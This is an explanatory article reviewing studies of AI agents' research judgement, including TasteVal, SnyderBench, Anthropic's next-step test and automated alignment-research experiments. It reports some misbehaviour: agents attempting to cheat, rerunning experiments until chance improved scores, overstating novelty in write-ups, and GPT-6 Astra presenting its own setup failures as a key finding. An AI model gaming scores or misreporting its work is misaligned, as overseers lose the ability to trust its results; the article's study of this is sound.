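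Fantl reports that Averroes Labs couldn't measure how much value is lost because the draw sometimes sends an agent to a project it considers second-rate. But these figures suggest how large that loss could be before the draw stops being worthwhile. If a second team on the same project adds nothing, the projects selected by the draw need to be on average at least 46% as valuable as the favourites ($52/112$). If every repeat is worth half as much as the first attempt, perhaps because it checks the result, the threshold rises to about 74%. A draw among options the agent already considers promising could plausibly meet either threshold, unless the field has only a few projects worth doing.

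Getting agents to use the method was harder than inventing it. Averroes Labs wrote a letter of advice to AI agents, put a link to it in the search results of about 5,300 agents that were looking for a research direction, and tried about 50 versions. Changing only the title raised the number of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the method from 4 out of 20 to 15 out of 16. Orders worked less well than advice. Asking agents to pass the letter on to colleagues cut the number of Claude Opus agents that used it from 56 to 29 out of 105. Many agents skipped the letter in favour of general classics such as Hamming's talk, which gives good advice to one scientist but doesn't cover what happens when a thousand identical scientists follow it.

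The agents also had to find the letter at the right moment. None of the 221 OpenAI agents reviewing the literature opened it. A laboratory that controls its own agents could avoid all this by putting the method in their instructions, or by having one program assign the projects.

A simpler remedy might be for agents to share their work. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks posting studies to a common server, reviewing each other's work and talking in chat rooms. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the research was rigorous but less novel than human research. People had set the topics, though, so the experiment is better evidence of what agents do with a topic than of how they would choose one.

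A single agent can also get stuck on its own earlier ideas. In *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026), an agent periodically split into several copies that kept its files but started with an empty conversation, and then continued from the copy with the highest score. Across 13 tasks, this improved the average score by 66.0% over a single run with the same amount of compute. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Zaharia, 2026) found improvements of up to 39% over a single agent when a team of agents periodically discarded everything except the best solution so far. Both methods need a score to decide what to keep. Forgetting may well help an agent come up with new ideas about what to study, but the agent still has to judge which ones are better.

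### Better designs for weaker questions

Hall and Myers let models choose almost any question in their field and then graded the question separately from the method. For their test, SnyderBench, they asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose research on cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, and together they produced over 260 usable proposals. Hall and Myers gave the models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser, as examples of good research taste.

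Doctoral candidates in American politics and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach people more about an important question if nobody knew the answers yet.

Early models did badly on design. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's published ones only 9% of the time. The early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, even though the two groups may differ in many other ways. From January 2026, nearly all the new models beat Snyder's designs. They looked for natural experiments, in which an accident or an arbitrary rule exposes some people to a change and leaves similar people unaffected.

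This is impressive, but the models had two advantages. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods for studying cause and effect have improved since then. Snyder also had to make the designs work with real data, whereas a model could propose a natural experiment without checking that the necessary records existed. Si and colleagues found that ideas from an earlier model weakened most when they had to work in practice.

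Graders generally found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's. But this time the comparison favoured Snyder, because the papers were among the most successful of a long career. The standard for questions may therefore have been higher than the standard for designs, which makes the results weaker evidence of a difference between the models' two skills than the headline suggests.

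### Does it matter who asks the question?

The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, so Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is a meaningful target for a model at all. They don't know, but they think it possible that quality here is what the economist Alex Imas calls a relational good, something people value because a human made it, whatever its objective worth.

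If that were the whole explanation, hiding the source should have removed Snyder's advantage, unless graders guessed which questions came from a human. They may have, as the reviewers in IdeaTaste usually did. It would help to know how often they were right and whether the models' questions did better when graders thought a human had written them.

Graders can disagree on many pairs and still share a preference. If their choices were random, Snyder and the models would each have won about half the comparisons. Suppose instead that every grader has a 65% chance of preferring Snyder's question in any pair. Two graders would then agree only 54.5% of the time ($0.65^2 + 0.35^2$), and a statistic that corrects for chance agreement would be zero. Yet Snyder would win about 130 of 200 independent comparisons, more than four standard errors above an even split. However, the AI graders could have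 produced much of the gap between Snyder and the models if they favoured Snyder more strongly than the human graders did.

A weaker version of the idea, that the value of a question often depends on its audience, is more convincing. Political scientists with different interests might then disagree for good reasons. But a model could learn what an audience cares about, just as a new doctoral student does. The safety researchers in TASTE also agreed 68% of the time on judgements they still held strongly after discussion, which is some evidence that experts in at least one field share a standard.

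To separate these explanations, researchers could show graders the same questions with the labels "human" and "AI" assigned at random, and ask them to judge some of the pairs again a month later. If their preferences followed the labels, Hall and Myers would be right about relational value. If the graders reversed their own choices, the problem would be noise. If each grader made the same choices both times but disagreed with the others, the graders would have different but stable standards, which a model could try to satisfy one at a time.

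Relational value matters least when an AI system is choosing how to improve itself. If a new memory helps the bookkeeping agent find the right ledger entries, the agent's users benefit equally no matter who thought of the memory.

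## How well do models steer research once the problem is fixed?

Once a laboratory has decided to rebuild an agent's memory, it can test the new memory with experiments instead of having someone grade the idea. It still has to judge which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure that judgement by its results.

In most tests of research agents, the same agent chooses the experiments and writes the code, so a low score could come from a poor choice or a bug. In TasteVal, the tested model designs each experiment and interprets the outcome, but it can't run experiment code. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, does that and isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

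Jaffe and Sherburn illustrate this with the nine-language task. The tested model might first ask for an equal share of unfiltered text from each language, as a baseline for judging more careful selections later. The coding agent assembles the text, trains a model on it and reports the error for each language, and the tested model decides what to try next.

The coding agent is told not to fill important gaps in its instructions. If it finds one, it marks the experiment as failed and explains what was missing. Separate monitoring models reject instructions that are too vague or too close to code, as well as reports that suggest what to do next. Without these rules, scores would partly reflect Opus 4.8's judgement.

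Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip for training AI models, and must finish within 120 hours of real time. The tested model runs one experiment at a time and receives each submission's score on a validation set, whose data it can inspect. The final score comes from a hidden test set.

The eight tasks include choosing training text, training language models from scratch, adapting existing ones, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. They left the nine-language task out of the benchmark.

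For comparison, they recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, then had at least two attempt each task with the same coding agent and budgets as the models. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline for each task is the best expert attempt, but a model's score is the average of six attempts, so a model that matched the typical expert would score below the baseline.

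### How much computing does good judgement save?

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which is how many times less computing a model needs than the expert baseline to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores, $s^*$. If the expert needed $h_E(s^*)$ hours to reach it and the model needed $h_M(s^*)$, the multiplier is

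$$m = \frac{h_E(s^*)}{h_M(s^*)}$$

The attempt with the lower final score counts as having used its whole budget. In the paper's example, an expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model had already reached after 20, so the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert had instead passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10/40, or 0.25.

The multiplier ignores how far a model gets after it passes the expert. Jaffe and Sherburn measure that separately with a *performance multiplier*, which compares final scores regardless of the computing used:

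$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

Here $y$ is the model's final test score, $y_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert baseline's, and $y_{\text{naive}}$ is that of a deliberately weak solution. A model whose test score is halfway between the weak solution's and the expert baseline's gets 0.5.

The compute multiplier can't distinguish between very weak models, because every model that never beats the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare older models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units. The table gives both measures for ten of the models they tested.

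| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (experts = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.24 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
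| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

A multiplier of 2.30 means that Opus 5.5 typically needs about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can vary between tasks by a factor of ten or more. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks, but scoring all models on the other seven barely changes their results.

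The models are much cheaper too. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the chip, while an expert attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. But the compute multiplier doesn't count the computing used to run the language models. At the price Jaffe and Sherburn assume for the chip, 40 hours cost $100, so nearly two-thirds of the $282 went to running the language models. The omission would matter less in a large laboratory, where a single experiment can occupy thousands of chips.

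Dividing the work between two agents could have put the tested models at a disadvantage, because they never see the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do everything itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate coding agent, so the division probably doesn't make much difference. An AI auditor also looked for cheating, and people checked the submissions it flagged. It flagged none of the final submissions from the four highest-scoring models in the table, so cheating doesn't explain the top scores.

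### Why does efficiency grow faster than the final score?

Between 2023 and December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the final score has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace.

They can both be true because research has diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of computing adds 0.1 to an expert's score, so that the expert has 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that works like this expert with $m$ times as much computing would finish with a score of

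$$s(m) = 1 + 0.1\log_2 m$$

If $m$ doubles every three months, it takes a year to rise from 0.25 to 4. The final score rises only from 0.8 to 1.2 in that year, and at that pace it would take about 20 months to double.

Diminishing returns may also explain part of the acceleration in the multiplier. An expert makes large gains in the first few hours and then has to work much harder for small ones. Once models reach that later stage, any further gain in score is worth a lot of computing. From o1 to GPT-5.2, the final score roughly tripled and the multiplier roughly quadrupled. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.8, the final score rose by 44% while the multiplier tripled. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by only 13% while the multiplier grew by a factor of 2.7.

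Shorter budgets provide some evidence for this. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut off all attempts after 10 hours, before the experts' progress had slowed as much, the final score doubled every 11.6 months instead of every 14.6, and the multiplier doubled more slowly than with 40 hours. The two trends were closer together but still far apart. It is also possible that the final score's growth did speed up, but the data are too noisy to establish it. The largest apparent break in the final score's trend falls on the same date, the release of GPT-5.2, but a break that size would appear by chance about 12% of the time.

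Whatever the cause, a lab that gets the old result in 17 hours has 23 hours of computing left for something else. But the best models' final results are only about 9% to 14% better than the experts', so "taste has doubled" does not mean that the research is twice as good.

### Habits of the experts

The best models lead even though they often skip precautions that a careful researcher would take. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when only the random starting point changed, then ignored any smaller improvement unless it held up in more than one run. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different starting point. If repeated runs typically differ by 0.02, a researcher who keeps every gain of 0.01 will soon be building on changes that only appeared to help by chance.

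The experts also watched their experiments more closely. Every expert asked a separate model how the coding agent was getting on, a median of 28 times per attempt. Only 69% of the models' attempts included any such question, with a median of four among those that did. Experts cancelled about 11% of the experiments they proposed, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5 and less than 1% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 usually cancelled only because of a bug. It tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, which left few chances to drop an idea halfway, whereas experts usually changed one thing at a time.

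Newer models, however, are better at using all the time they have. Older ones such as o1 often made one workable submission and then spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings. After 30 hours, 21% of GPT-5's attempts still improved on their chosen submission, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

Some of the experts' habits appear when a model has to think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had ended. It began to predict results in numbers before seeing them, list conditions for stopping an experiment early, and search the literature more widely. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost by 53%. The interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. But Opus 5.0 had also scored 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its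 highest, which makes a real benefit more plausible. If the benefit is real, a laboratory can improve a model's experimental taste by paying for more reasoning.

### Did the models invent anything?

A model could score well by searching patiently through known methods. To find out how original the solutions were, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes:

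- *Tuned* submissions follow an existing recipe and adjust its settings.
- *Composed* submissions combine published components in a new way.
- *Modified* submissions change the structure of at least one component.
- *Invented* submissions contain a component that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions was classed as "invented", and neither were any of the roughly 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of attempts, including those that tested failed ideas. Most submissions with a multiplier below 0.5 were "tuned", while most of the better ones were "composed". "Modified" submissions were very rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

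Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed, 8% modified and none invented, so the lack of invention doesn't distinguish the models from the experts. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to succeed, or Fable 5.0 may have applied a very strict standard for invention. Either way, TasteVal provides little evidence about whether models can match researchers who do invent things.

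Jaffe and Sherburn write that models have gained by getting better at adjusting settings and adapting known methods. They caution that the multiplier may stop doubling so quickly if those gains run out and further progress needs new ideas.

### Hiding the scoring function

The validation score makes TasteVal easier than most real research. It is quick, has little noise and comes from the same kind of data as the final test. Researchers at a leading laboratory often have to build their own measure of progress, which may be poor.

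For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions in which the tested model has no validation data and no scores. It knows that its submission will be scored on hidden data, but not how. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both roughly halved, but with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with the experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts kept their validation scores and might have lost just as much without them.

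Both models nearly always responded by building their own test. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the scores it got that way often predicted the real scores poorly.

Even then, the model only has to guess at a measure that someone else has chosen, whereas the bookkeeping agent would have to decide whether its measure should include fraud warnings.

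### Can models predict an experiment's result?

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can predict an experiment's result, which could spare researchers from running it. They used 1,173 experiments that people and models had proposed during the main study. For each experiment, a model read the description, along with the earlier experiments and their scores from the same attempt, and predicted the new score.

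A miss of 0.03 could be large on one task and tiny on another, so they divided each error by the average change between earlier scores in that attempt. If $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the earlier scores, $y$ is the new one and $\hat y$ is the prediction, the scaled error is

$$e = \frac{|\hat y - y|}{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=2}^{k}|y_j - y_{j-1}|}$$

with a maximum of 2. For example, earlier scores of 3.50, 3.40 and 3.42 changed by 0.06 on average, so a prediction that misses by 0.03 has a scaled error of 0.5.

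Using the last score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gives 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error at roughly 0.41. At the present rate of improvement, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

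Models can predict a fair amount, but they still learn a lot by running the experiment. Their prediction error has fallen steadily, by about 0.05 a year, and a single smooth curve fits the whole period since GPT-4 Turbo fairly well. If better prediction were the main reason the compute multiplier started growing faster in December 2025, the error would probably have started to fall faster then too. The faster growth may come more from the newest models having better first ideas or making better use of results.

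### Is this really taste?

Jaffe and Sherburn say TasteVal measures *experimental* taste, and they list "picking problems worth solving" among the significant aspects of taste they leave out. Still, Hall and Myers, who found with SnyderBench that models' questions lag behind their designs, describe TasteVal's trend as a doubling of AI's "ability to self-direct research". That overstates the evidence, because people chose all of TasteVal's problems. Jaffe and Sherburn's forecasts from the trend also assume that the unmeasured parts of taste improve at the same rate, which TasteVal can't test.

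Even experimental taste may not carry over fully to a leading laboratory. Scoring a submission in TasteVal usually takes less than ten minutes, and one chip is enough for any experiment. A team training a large model may wait weeks for a result, can run few repeats and has to guess whether a trick that works on a small model will work on a big one. It also runs many experiments at once, so it has to choose a whole batch before seeing any of the results, whereas TasteVal allows a new decision after each experiment.

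### Anthropic's test of next steps

Anthropic tested a similar kind of judgement on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that delayed the investigation. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the researcher's step or the proposed one was better.

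Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be considerably smaller or larger than 13 points.

Neither figure means that a model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's step had turned out badly. Anthropic says the comparison is not like-for-like. A model could do well by suggesting almost any other sensible step. Some of the detours may also have been good decisions at the time but unlucky, and a judge who knows the outcome may be too hard on them.

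Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons with Anthropic's researchers, but it would be misleading to treat this as a sign of equality. In TasteVal, it needed about eight times as much compute as the best experts. The experts and tasks were different, but the selection of moments probably explains much of the difference in results.

Another problem is that the judge, a Claude model, might favor suggestions from other Claude models. To check for this, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had already been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, so the judge doesn't automatically choose them, though a milder bias is still possible. The judge also had the outcome of the researcher's step but had to predict the outcome of the model's, because nobody had carried it out.

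The results for strong and weak moves can be combined to estimate how a model might do in ordinary work. Suppose a share $d$ of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. A model that wins 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong moves would win overall at a rate of

$$0.64d + 0.20(1-d)$$

This reaches 50% only if about 68% of the researchers' decisions are detours, which seems very unlikely for people who are good at their jobs. But the calculation is somewhat unfair to the models. When a researcher makes a good decision, an equally good model will often suggest the same thing, and a matching suggestion can't be better than the researcher's.

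Such a model may be useful mainly for catching mistakes. If it could recognise when a researcher was about to take a detour, a success rate of 64% would save a lot of time. But the test did not identify these moments for the model, and a researcher who always followed its advice would also give up many good moves.

Mythos Preview's score is also the latest available, and the model is now more than seven months old. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly publishing figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its computing power. The proposed figures don't include the next-step test.

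## What happens when AI agents run whole research projects?

An agent that runs a whole project has to build on its own earlier decisions. If it tests its best idea on unsuitable data on the first day, it may drop that idea and spend the rest of the week on a worse one. Several groups gave agents whole projects in 2025 and 2026. People fixed part of the work every time, and how much they fixed seems to have greatly affected the results.

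### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents work on a simplified version of this problem, in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor. The small model labels training examples, some of them wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The goal is for the larger model to become as accurate as it would be with correct labels. In the worst case, it does no better than the small model.

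The score was the share of that gap that a training method recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is the larger model's accuracy after learning from the small one, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the small model's accuracy, and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ is the larger model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If $a_{\text{weak}}$ is 60% and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the larger model reaches an accuracy of about 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means about 79.4%.

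People chose the problem, the two models, the data and the score. The two researchers who recovered 23% of the gap in a week tuned four methods from earlier papers, using the task of predicting which chat replies people prefer. The nine agents that recovered 97% ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for five days, a combined 800 hours of work, and cost about $18,000. They chose their own methods and shared their results and code. One of their stranger methods kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the larger model already grouped them internally.

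The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers only tuned existing methods and had less working time. The agents could also request unlimited scores, so some of the 97% may come from fitting the test data. Results in other subjects provide a better check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, still double the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse.

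Each agent had started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as giving some examples more weight than others. When Wen and colleagues left these suggestions out, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. They still reached almost three times the human score, but they closed at most 69% of the gap, compared with 97% with the suggestions.

More detailed guidance made the agents less effective. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled didn't work. A fixed workflow also held the agents back, because it led them to start full-scale training before they had tested an idea at small scale.

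Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It added 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They tested only one method there and suspect that they used it badly, but they also warn that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. The score didn't discourage this, because it didn't measure whether a method would work at a larger scale.

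### Thirty human ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to fix ten known faults of language models. These included flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, obeying disguised harmful requests, and deception (asserting something the model has elsewhere shown it knows to be false). People chose the faults, a small open model to repair for each, and three to five benchmarks to measure success. They also banned copying answers from a stronger model and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

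Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods and saw each other's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. If a method closes a share $c_b$ of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on benchmark $b$, its overall score over $n$ benchmarks is the geometric mean:

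$$S = \Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\Big)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third scores about 19%, compared with an ordinary average of 54%. This makes it hard to score well by improving on only some of the benchmarks.

The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten faults. The top method for each fault also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In both the April and August studies, some agents tried to cheat, but Anthropic excluded the attempts it caught from the reported results.

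For comparison, 28 safety researchers wrote 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' score is the highest of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest-scoring one would typically score about 2.6 standard errors above its true performance.

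Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%. However, the human figure is the average of the researchers' untested proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Both methods shared a central idea, training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The agents' advantage seems to have come more from refining a direction than from finding one that people had missed.

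Chen and colleagues then tested whether the starting idea mattered. They launched 30 runs that each began with a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, on the same seven faults and the same models. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and then try to improve it. After giving it a fair trial, they could switch to a different approach if that was clearly better. The runs with human ideas did no better than the others.

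This is good evidence that the agents could choose training methods without an expert's help. The experiment shows very little about whether they could choose goals, because a "direction" in it was a way to raise a score that people had already chosen. An agent could try to reduce flattery by training the model to prefer one kind of answer over another, but it could not decide that a fault missing from the list mattered more. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents would have no score to improve if a fault had no benchmark.

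The result also doesn't mean that the human ideas were bad. Both groups of agents read the same literature, which may already have contained much of what the researchers could contribute. The researchers made a single proposal at the start, whereas a supervisor might look at the results a day later and suggest a different approach.

The choice of benchmarks mattered much more than the starting idea. In a separate experiment, a team of agents had only one benchmark to guide its work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it barely generalized, closing 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and worsening performance on another.

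Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to production. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. After more than 50 attempts over 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is more encouraging than the April attempt with Sonnet 4, but the agent was working to improve the score on that same audit, so the comparison probably makes its method look better than it is.

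### Why did starting directions help in April but not in August?

The April suggestions were too vague to contain much expertise. They probably helped by getting the agents to pursue different directions. In August's main comparison, every agent on a team received the same human idea, so the idea couldn't help in that way.

Chen and colleagues did try giving each agent on a team a different idea. They worked on disguised harmful requests and ran three kinds of team seven times each: one with no human ideas, one with a single shared idea and one with five different ideas. The different ideas didn't raise the score, and the extra variety soon disappeared. Chen and colleagues measured variety by sorting methods into eight families and calculating the entropy of the mix:

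$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{8} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of recent methods in family $i$. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, which is like using 3.7 families equally, and teams with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The difference was gone within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, as if 92% of their methods came from one family and 8% from another. In April, by contrast, the agents with different suggestions stayed spread out.

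Crowding onto the same method probably also did less harm in August than in April. On the flattery task in August, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, and the agents kept improving the score by refining it. In April, the known methods recovered only 23% of the gap, so agents that settled early on a familiar approach could have missed larger improvements.

Chance may explain part of the difference, because Wen and colleagues ran only one team with suggestions and one without. The August agents also used a newer model, which may need less help. Repeating the April comparison several times with the newer model would help separate these explanations.

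### Can agents produce publishable papers?

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system that generated research ideas, designed experiments, and wrote and reviewed machine learning papers. People supplied the research areas, which included language modelling. A second version, which worked without code templates, produced three papers that entered blind review at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, but the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

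How impressive this is depends on how selective the workshop was. If reviewers accept a share $q$ of submissions, the chance that at least one of three independent, average papers passes is

$$1-(1-q)^3$$

which is 66% when $q$ is 0.3 and 97% when $q$ is 0.7. So one acceptance out of three would be weak evidence of above-average research even at a fairly selective workshop.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that developers can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. They devised a test that doesn't rely on anonymous reviewers. They worked with researchers who had written two papers for NeurIPS but not yet published them, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other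 was how to detect when a table of data differs from the data a model was built to handle.

People set the research question, the budget and the goal, which was a paper good enough for NeurIPS. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on language models, and chips for experiments. It chose the hypotheses, data, experiments and conclusions. It had no score to optimize, but it could ask AI reviewers to comment on its drafts. Researchers who had worked on the original papers gave one of the resulting papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

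The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The bigger problems were that the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and rejected the most ambitious ones too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

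A failed pilot is a poor reason to abandon an idea if the pilot would probably have missed a real effect. Suppose a small test has a 40% chance of detecting a method that works. An agent that drops every idea after one failed test will discard about 60% of its good ones.

Criticism didn't lead the agents to fix their research. Their own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at recognising weak research than at improving it, but both papers were weak, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

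The study covered only two questions, which is too few to show how often agents fail at such projects. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent did find suitable real data, but it had many of the same problems and used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

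The agents at least reported their disappointing results honestly. Similarly, Maier reports that in the society of 936 AI scientists, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. This habit is useful, but an agent can report a result carefully even if the result wasn't worth pursuing.

### Rediscovering a training technique

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a project with a score but a more demanding goal. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. Epoch supplied a strong existing method to beat and the measure of success, and the agents chose what to try. Epoch then compared their techniques with one that human researchers had recently published and neither agent had seen. In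 that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% before adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both agents also reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better result, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were.

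A lack of computing power probably doesn't explain this. In Anthropic's August study, 150 methods at half an hour each took about 75 chip-hours of training per fault, and each agent here had 40 times as much.

The choice of direction explains only part of the models' shortfall. Some newer models had probably seen the human technique in training, yet still didn't match its performance. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of the models by partly rebuilding the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments, even though the technique works. It may have judged poorly when to stop, or its implementation may have been faulty.

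The human technique also set a high standard, because researchers had published it after it succeeded. Most attempts to invent a training technique would probably look poor next to a published success, so the 15% figure is not a comparison with a typical researcher's project.

### Research tasks at Epoch

Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff chose the tasks and listed what a good answer needed, and the models decided how to meet those requirements. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. These models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

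Interpreting results was difficult too. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' responses that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who trusted that finding might have spent weeks investigating a weakness that didn't exist.

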